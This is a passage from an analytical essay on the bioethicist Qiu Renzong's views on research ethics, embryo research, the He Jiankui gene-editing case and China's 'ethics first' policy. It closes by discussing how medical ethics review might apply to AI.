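Qiu was more direct in the 2020 forum that Jia co-chaired. The neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo said ethical standards are the same for everyone, but attitudes to matters such as abortion vary with religion and culture. He asked how rules could take account of this and still win everyone's agreement.

Qiu began with biology. The Human Genome Project had found that all races and ethnic groups are similar under the skin, which he took as strong evidence for Confucius's saying that people are alike by nature and grow apart through their practices. People had once lived in isolation, but now they were in close contact and shared a common understanding. In particular, they all agreed on the basic principles of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research on people that followed the trial of the Nazi doctors.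 Qiu reduced the Code to two principles:

- Research must benefit society, and researchers must keep the risks as low and the benefits as high as they can.
- Researchers must obtain informed consent from everyone who takes part.

Ethics review committees had grown out of these principles. He said it would therefore be "ridiculous" to reject such norms by stressing China's cultural characteristics.

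The conclusion is more convincing than the argument for it. Similar genes do not show that people have similar values, and by Qiu's own 2015 rule they could not show what anyone ought to do. The saying from Confucius supports Poo's position as much as Qiu's, since Poo was asking about the practices that drive people apart. The claim that everyone agrees is about people's opinions, so anyone who rejected the Code would be a counterexample.

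A better argument would start from the harms the Code protects people against. Unit 731 experimented on Chinese prisoners, who suffered whether or not their culture had a word for autonomy. It also matters who appeals to culture, because a researcher who says that Chinese participants do not need to give consent is speaking for other people and could ask them what they think.

Agreement on the two principles leaves much unsettled, partly because the Code covers research, while Fan's main examples concern treatment. Someone can accept all of the Code and still think that a sick woman's family should help decide whether she takes her medication.

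People who share the same principles of research ethics can still disagree about a study. Qiu gave the example of research in Africa in the 1990s that compared a short course of the HIV drug AZT with a placebo, to see whether it would stop pregnant women from infecting their babies. Critics objected that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's research code, required the control group to receive the best current treatment. Qiu thought the critics had deduced their answer from a rule and ignored the fact that African patients had no treatment at all. The critics could reply that the patients had none because of its price, and that rich sponsors could have paid for it. Both sides wanted to keep the risks low, but they disagreed about whether to compare the trial with the care these women would otherwise have had or with the best care available anywhere.

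Qiu was surely right that rules need judgement. In another of his examples, doctors left a dying patient untreated because they lacked the consent that a ministry rule demanded. But a sponsor would also say "conditions are different here" when moving a doubtful trial to a poor country, which Qiu strongly opposed. He needs some way to distinguish a local fact that changes what the principles require from a local excuse for ignoring them, and poverty can be either. In the forum he suggested that China draft a standard, invite foreign experts to debate it, and then write binding rules that take the Chinese situation into account. The debate would at least expose any excuses to people with no stake in accepting them.

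### Embryo research

Qiu had himself appealed to Chinese culture in discussing embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying human embryos a few days old. According to Rosemann and Luo's *Attitudes Towards the Donation of Human Embryos for Stem Cell Research* (2018), Qiu argued in 2007 that embryo donation for research faces fewer moral obstacles in China than in the West, especially in Christian societies. A central reason he gave was the influence of Confucian thought, which holds that a person begins at birth.

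Qiu still held that an embryo, unlike a placenta, is human biological life and deserves due respect, according to his colleague Wang Yanguang. In Wang's summary, scientists need a sufficient reason to destroy an embryo, and the prospect of saving many lives can be one. Qiu also wanted regulations to protect the donors.

This does not conflict with the Nuremberg argument. The Code protects people who take part in research but does not settle whether an embryo is a person. Qiu wanted safeguards for the couple who donate the embryo, in China as elsewhere.

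The 2007 view is harder to reconcile with the 2015 essay. If Confucius's opinion could not settle whether people may sell organs, it cannot settle whether they may destroy embryos either. Qiu could answer that he was only predicting how Chinese donors would feel, but that is a factual claim, and the evidence gathered since is mostly against it.

In March 2008 Rosemann and Luo surveyed 427 students at two universities in Wuhan. Only 5.6% said that a human being's life starts at birth, while 51.1% chose fertilisation. About half would refuse to donate embryos for stem cell research, compared with 46% in a British survey. Of those who would refuse, 57% agreed that using an embryo is the same as taking a life, or 29% of all the students. A separate study of Chinese IVF patients, who had real embryos to decide about, found that 58.8% would refuse. The Confucian view was never the only one in China.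 Song Guobin, who wrote the 1933 book on medical ethics, thought that a fetus had human rights from the moment it formed.

The survey sampled students in one city, not the Chinese public, and its question did not quite test Qiu's view. Qiu agreed that an embryo is human life and denied only that it is a person, so a student could choose "fertilisation" and still agree with him. The answers of students who equated using an embryo with taking a life are much harder to reconcile with his position.

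Qiu could have defended the research without Confucius, for example by arguing that an embryo a few days old has no nervous system and cannot feel anything. Only 2.6% of the Wuhan students said that human life begins when the nervous system develops, but by Qiu's own account of ethics, a poll could not refute that argument either.

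## From gene editing to AI

The stem-cell debate concerned embryos that stayed in the laboratory, but gene editing made it possible to alter an embryo and let it grow into a child. Qiu had worried about a similar prospect since at least 2001. He came to think that rules must come before risky research, and by 2019 he was applying this view to AI as well.

### People as products

In *高新生命技术的伦理问题* ("Ethical Issues in Advanced Life Technologies"), Qiu (2001) accepted that globalisation and high technology were unavoidable and good for China's development. But he wrote that globalisation tends to turn everything into a commodity and that advanced technology tends to turn people into objects. Some people already wanted to design babies, and Qiu asked whether anyone could design and manufacture a human being like any other object.

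Either of these worries can arise without the other. A clinic that sells kidneys treats the body as a commodity without designing anything, and parents who choose their child's genes may treat the child as an object even if nothing is bought or sold. Qiu thought the question of design depended on human worth and dignity. Appealing to these doesn't settle much, because parents who want to spare a child a fatal disease can also say they are respecting the child's worth.

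Qiu also argued that the effects of these technologies may reach all of humanity, and that so many of the factors involved are unknown that the usual tools, such as cost–benefit analysis and risk assessment, do not work. He therefore relied on ethical principles instead, adding solidarity to the four standard principles of bioethics. But two of those four are to benefit people and not to harm them, and nobody can follow these without some estimate of the consequences.

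Qiu's main example, transplanting animal organs into people, shows how hard such estimates are to make. In 1964 six patients received chimpanzee kidneys. Five died within days and one lived for nine months. A baby girl who received a baboon's heart in 1984 survived for 20 days. Yet pig heart valves, which British surgeons first tried in 1964, had become routine. Patients also die while doctors wait for better knowledge. By Qiu's figures, Britain had enough human organs for only half the patients who needed them, and the rest died waiting.

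### Editing embryos

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou edited human embryos in the laboratory for the first time. The embryos, which hospitals had discarded, could not have developed into babies. The team altered a gene involved in β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that most Western scientists disapproved, but that Qiu defended the experiment as basic research.

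Qiu would allow scientists to edit a patient's body cells and to edit embryos that stay in the laboratory, but would prohibit them from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo or editing genes to enhance people. Many Chinese ethicists agreed with him, though not all. *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called the official decision to support Huang a close call. Two ministries had asked Zhai Xiaomei, Qiu's frequent co-author, to draft a response, and opinions were divided.

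He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, crossed Qiu's line. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA, to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers in the project had HIV and the mothers did not.

In *Making sense of it all*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) described what was wrong with the experiment. The consent form called it AIDS vaccine research. The couples did not learn that washing the father's sperm before fertilisation could prevent infection, although the team did wash it. Neither girl had the exact mutation the team was aiming for, and both had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

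In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019) raised an objection that would hold even if the editing had gone perfectly. If the girls never catch HIV, nobody can be certain that the editing protected them. Nobody can say whether it made them more vulnerable to other infections or how it will affect their children. Researchers therefore cannot reliably weigh the risks against the benefits, so they cannot give parents the information that informed consent requires.

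This is a better use of uncertainty than Qiu's in 2001, but it may rule out too much, since the first person to take any new drug also faces unknown risks. One answer is that an adult volunteer in a drug trial can consent to those risks, while an edited embryo cannot and may pass the change on to descendants. That would explain why Qiu allowed the editing of body cells but opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

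In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The charge applied because he had no medical licence, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might not have faced it. China later amended its Civil Code and Criminal Law to prohibit anyone from implanting edited embryos in people or animals.

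### The 2019 *Nature* comment

In May 2019, before the verdict, Lei Ruipeng, Zhai, Zhu Wei and Qiu published "Reboot ethics governance in China" in *Nature*. They criticised He Jiankui's secrecy and the environment that had encouraged him. They wrote that Chinese researchers who could claim to be first in Asia or the world received disproportionate rewards in peer review, hiring and funding. *Scientific American* highlighted their term *jigong jinli*, the pursuit of quick success and short-term gain.

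Wang (2019), in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, a news item from Lei's university, summarised the six recommendations:

- Government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for gene editing, stem cells and similar biotechnologies before anyone develops or uses them.
- Researchers should enter their trial protocols and ethics approvals in a national registry that anyone can consult.
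- The National Health Commission should supervise all gene-editing centres and IVF clinics, public and private, and their staff should have ethics training.
- The national academies of science and medical science should circulate the rules, proper consent procedures and news of the field, which would also help researchers notice violations.
- The government should support more bioethics teaching, for journalists as well as scientists.
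- The government should act against discrimination towards disabled people, whom a few scholars had classed as "dysgenic".

The four thought gene editing should not go ahead without the last item. Parents can hardly choose freely whether to edit out a disability if their society treats disabled people as mistakes. A commentary in BioNews later complained that China's new genome-editing guidelines did not address stigma or discrimination.

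All the technologies Wang named are biological. Neither Wang's summary nor the account in Cohen (2019), *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation*, mentions AI, so AI was at most a side issue in the comment.

The registry was probably the most useful proposal, but only if somebody checks the entries. According to He Jiankui's own documents, he registered the project with the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry on 8 November 2018, about twenty months after he began recruiting couples. Investigators in Guangdong province also found that he had forged his ethics review papers. A forger can ignore a registration rule too, but an open registry would at least let members of a review committee see that somebody had claimed their approval.

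Qiu also wanted the registry to publish the findings of misconduct investigations. He told Cohen that He Jiankui "could not be the only person responsible", and that investigators should look at his collaborators in China and the United States, the IVF clinics and any officials involved. Qiu did not believe the government as such had taken part, but he said he could not rule out individual officials. He also objected that nobody had disclosed who the investigators were or how they had worked. Arthur Caplan, an American bioethicist, called the *Nature* comment "courageous".

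### Why officials did not enforce the rules

Qiu explained the weak enforcement most fully at the forum where he defended the Nuremberg Code. The forum took place some time after June 2019, and the *National Science Review* published Jia's record of it in October 2020. Qiu said China already had detailed rules on the ethics review of medical research, but some people avoided them because they had conflicts of interest. He wanted the government to revoke policies that only encouraged scientists to make money. He also wanted better supervision of military hospitals, and Zhai agreed that they should come under the same national policy as everyone else.

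Zhai put more weight on competence. Until then, a study had needed approval only from the committee at the researcher's own institution, and some committees were much better than others. China now planned to send riskier studies to provincial or national committees. This would help where local committees lacked knowledge, and it would also reduce the influence of money if the higher committee had no stake in the result.

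Qiu's explanation went back further, to the 863 Program, the state plan for high technology named for March 1986. Scientists had invited him to help draft it, and he recalled that some policymakers thought it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. Qiu suspected that this attitude had survived. He added that some officials saw ethics as the enemy of science and thought China could move faster with looser rules than those abroad.

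This is one man's memory, decades later, but Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at CASS and another member of the forum, described a similar attitude. He said that some Chinese scientists and policymakers still regarded loose ethical requirements as a competitive advantage. The argument has some merit, and people outside China make it too. Zou and colleagues cited Michael Morrison of Oxford University, who warned that overly strict rules on gene editing could hold back a country's biotechnology industry. But loose requirements can also do harm, much of it to other researchers in the field, as He Jiankui's experiment did when it damaged the reputation of Chinese biotechnology.

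### Ethical thinking ahead

Qiu's remedy was *lun li xian xing* (伦理先行), which he called "ethical thinking ahead" in English. As Zhai and colleagues explained, ethicists and regulators first investigate a new technology and debate its ethics, and then write tentative rules. Scientists may launch a project only after that, and they need approval from their institution's committee, a provincial or municipal committee, and a national one. The regulators revise the rules as they learn more. Because technologies carry different dangers, each needs its own rules.

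They contrasted this with the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which they took to mean being very permissive about experiments with new technology. They wrote that this might be acceptable for familiar technologies, but not for this new generation. A proactionary thinker would reply that delay also kills people, as Qiu's own figures on organ shortages suggest.

Thinking ahead is also difficult because people mostly learn what a technology does by going ahead with it. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control when its effects are hard to foresee, but has become hard to control by the time they are obvious. Tentative rules are a sensible response, though they work only if regulators revise them.

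In their essay, published in the summer of 2019, a few months before Covid-19, Zhai, Lei and Qiu gave AI as an example of a technology that raises unprecedented ethical problems. They expected it to help doctors diagnose disease earlier and choose treatments, and to help health officials detect outbreaks and distribute resources. But they worried that programs that learn from data sorted by race, gender or income can build racist or sexist assumptions into their predictions. They also worried that past behaviour may be a poor guide to what people will do in an unprecedented emergency, such as a viral epidemic.

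However, the essay's list of technologies for which Chinese bioethicists planned to draft rules does not include AI. Qiu may have written more about AI in Chinese, but this single paragraph is the fullest discussion that is easy to find under his name. It is about medicine and doesn't cover AI systems that act on their own or that people might lose control of.

### How far the medical model carries over

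Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised the main difficulty in the forum. According to Jia's profile *Yi Zeng* (2020), Zeng jointly led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Life scientists have ethical guidelines for their experiments, Zeng said, but the ethics of AI covers research, development and use. Governments therefore have to regulate AI products as well as AI researchers.

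Medicine also has rules for products. China's drug regulator supervises medicines and medical devices as well as drug trials, and drug regulators can generally withdraw a product after patients have started using it. So Zeng's point counts against extending research ethics alone to AI, but much less against learning from medicine. Most of Qiu's proposals come from research ethics.

Suppose a hospital tests a program that reads chest scans. During the trial, nearly everything Qiu asked for makes sense, including a protocol, a committee and patients' right to refuse to take part. Once the hospital buys the program and the trial ends, there are no more research participants, but the program can still make mistakes. Even if every patient whose scans were used to train it consented, it may miss disease more often in women because doctors did so in the past. Informed consent protects the people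 who supply the data, but it doesn't protect women scanned later from these errors.

A general chatbot fits Qiu's call for specific rules for each technology even less well, because the same model can draft a letter and advise on a drug dose. Rules for each use might work better. Duan came close to this view in the forum. He supported considering ethics in advance, but said that abstract norms were not enough for AI and that people should test the product itself, checking whether its algorithm is transparent and interpretable, before they use it widely.

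Qiu's account of conflicts of interest applies to AI with little change. He and his co-authors wrote that scientists are as prone to self-deception as anyone when fame and fortune are at stake, and that self-regulation is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Both points surely apply to a company deciding whether its own model is safe to sell.

Qiu also thought that his colleagues were neglecting the subject. He told the forum that very few Chinese ethicists attended international conferences on AI ethics, and that people who studied only history could not expect a voice on practical issues. "You have no right to speak without investigation", he said, echoing a well-known maxim of Mao's. His criticism was less fair about publications than about conferences, since *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) reported that Chinese scholars had by then published a great number of articles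 on the subject, though these may have included little investigation of AI in practice.

By then *lun li xian xing* was also becoming state policy, under the English name "ethics first". *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described it as a move from reacting to scandals to anticipating them, and traced the need for it to the He Jiankui case. National guidance of March 2022, which CSET translated as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, named AI alongside medicine and the life sciences as a field that particularly needs ethical scrutiny. An earlier draft, which CSET also translated, listed "ethics first" as a basic requirement. It explained that ethics should permeate the whole process of research and development, which is closer to Zeng's view than to a check before work begins.

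The policy uses the same phrase as Qiu, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because Duan and others were using the phrase too. Qiu did tell Cohen that health officials had often accepted his and his colleagues' suggestions when drafting regulations.

### Research participants and the death of Mei

In February 2023, four Chinese government bodies issued new measures for ethics review. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's new bioethics guideline 'most comprehensive' since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*, the previous version, from 2016, covered only biomedical research in medical institutions. The new version also covered universities and research institutes, and gave more detail on informed consent and penalties.

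Qiu welcomed a change of wording. In a remark dated 17 March 2023 on a Chinese Academy of Sciences web page, he noted that the measures were the first in China to call healthy volunteers and patients "research participants" instead of "subjects". He said that this affirmed their moral status as contributors to science, and would make them more enthusiastic and the research more effective. The first reason answers his old worry about turning people into objects. The second would appeal to an official who cared only about results. (Just above it, the page carries a comment on calls to pause ChatGPT research. That comment is by somebody else.)

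Two years later a six-year-old girl died in a gene-editing trial in Shanghai. The science writer Jane Qiu (2026) told her story in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, using the pseudonym Mei for the girl. Mei had a rare mutation linked to developmental delay and autism-like traits, but her condition was mild, and she was improving with therapy and special education. Her parents paid $860,000 to the team of the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong to develop a treatment for her alone. On 24 March 2025 doctors injected trillions of virus particles carrying gene editors into her spinal canal. She developed a fever and kidney failure and died within days.

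The consent form did not mention the possibility of death. Xinhua Hospital approved the treatment before toxicology results showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys that received similar treatments. A year after Mei died, the team published its preclinical findings in *Nature* without disclosing her death, which became public only in July 2026.

Qiu Renzong was referring to this trial in his "rubber stamp" complaint to Caixin, published on 8 August. He also said that the researchers had not put the participant's safety first. Three months later, a Shanghai government investigation confirmed the main lapses, including the early approval.

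Mei's treatment fell on the permitted side of the line Qiu drew in 2015, since it targeted a patient's brain and was not meant to alter her descendants. Unlike He Jiankui, who forged his ethics approval, Mei's doctors had a real one. This matters for Qiu's remedy, because more rules would not have helped much if the people applying them were willing to approve a treatment before the safety results came in. Because Mei's parents were paying, the researchers were also sellers, the kind of conflict of interest Qiu had complained about in the forum.

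The 2022 guidance gives universities, laboratories and other research institutions the main responsibility for reviewing AI research as well. Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and Ethics"), quoted Liu Jurong of Guangzhou Medical University as saying that "ethics first" was now national policy but that review committees still varied widely in ability. Liu wanted every committee to include specialists in the technology under review, or at least to hire them as advisers. Reviewing medical AI would require examining the data closely, because a program that is wrong slightly too often about one group of patients may harm many of them before any single doctor notices.
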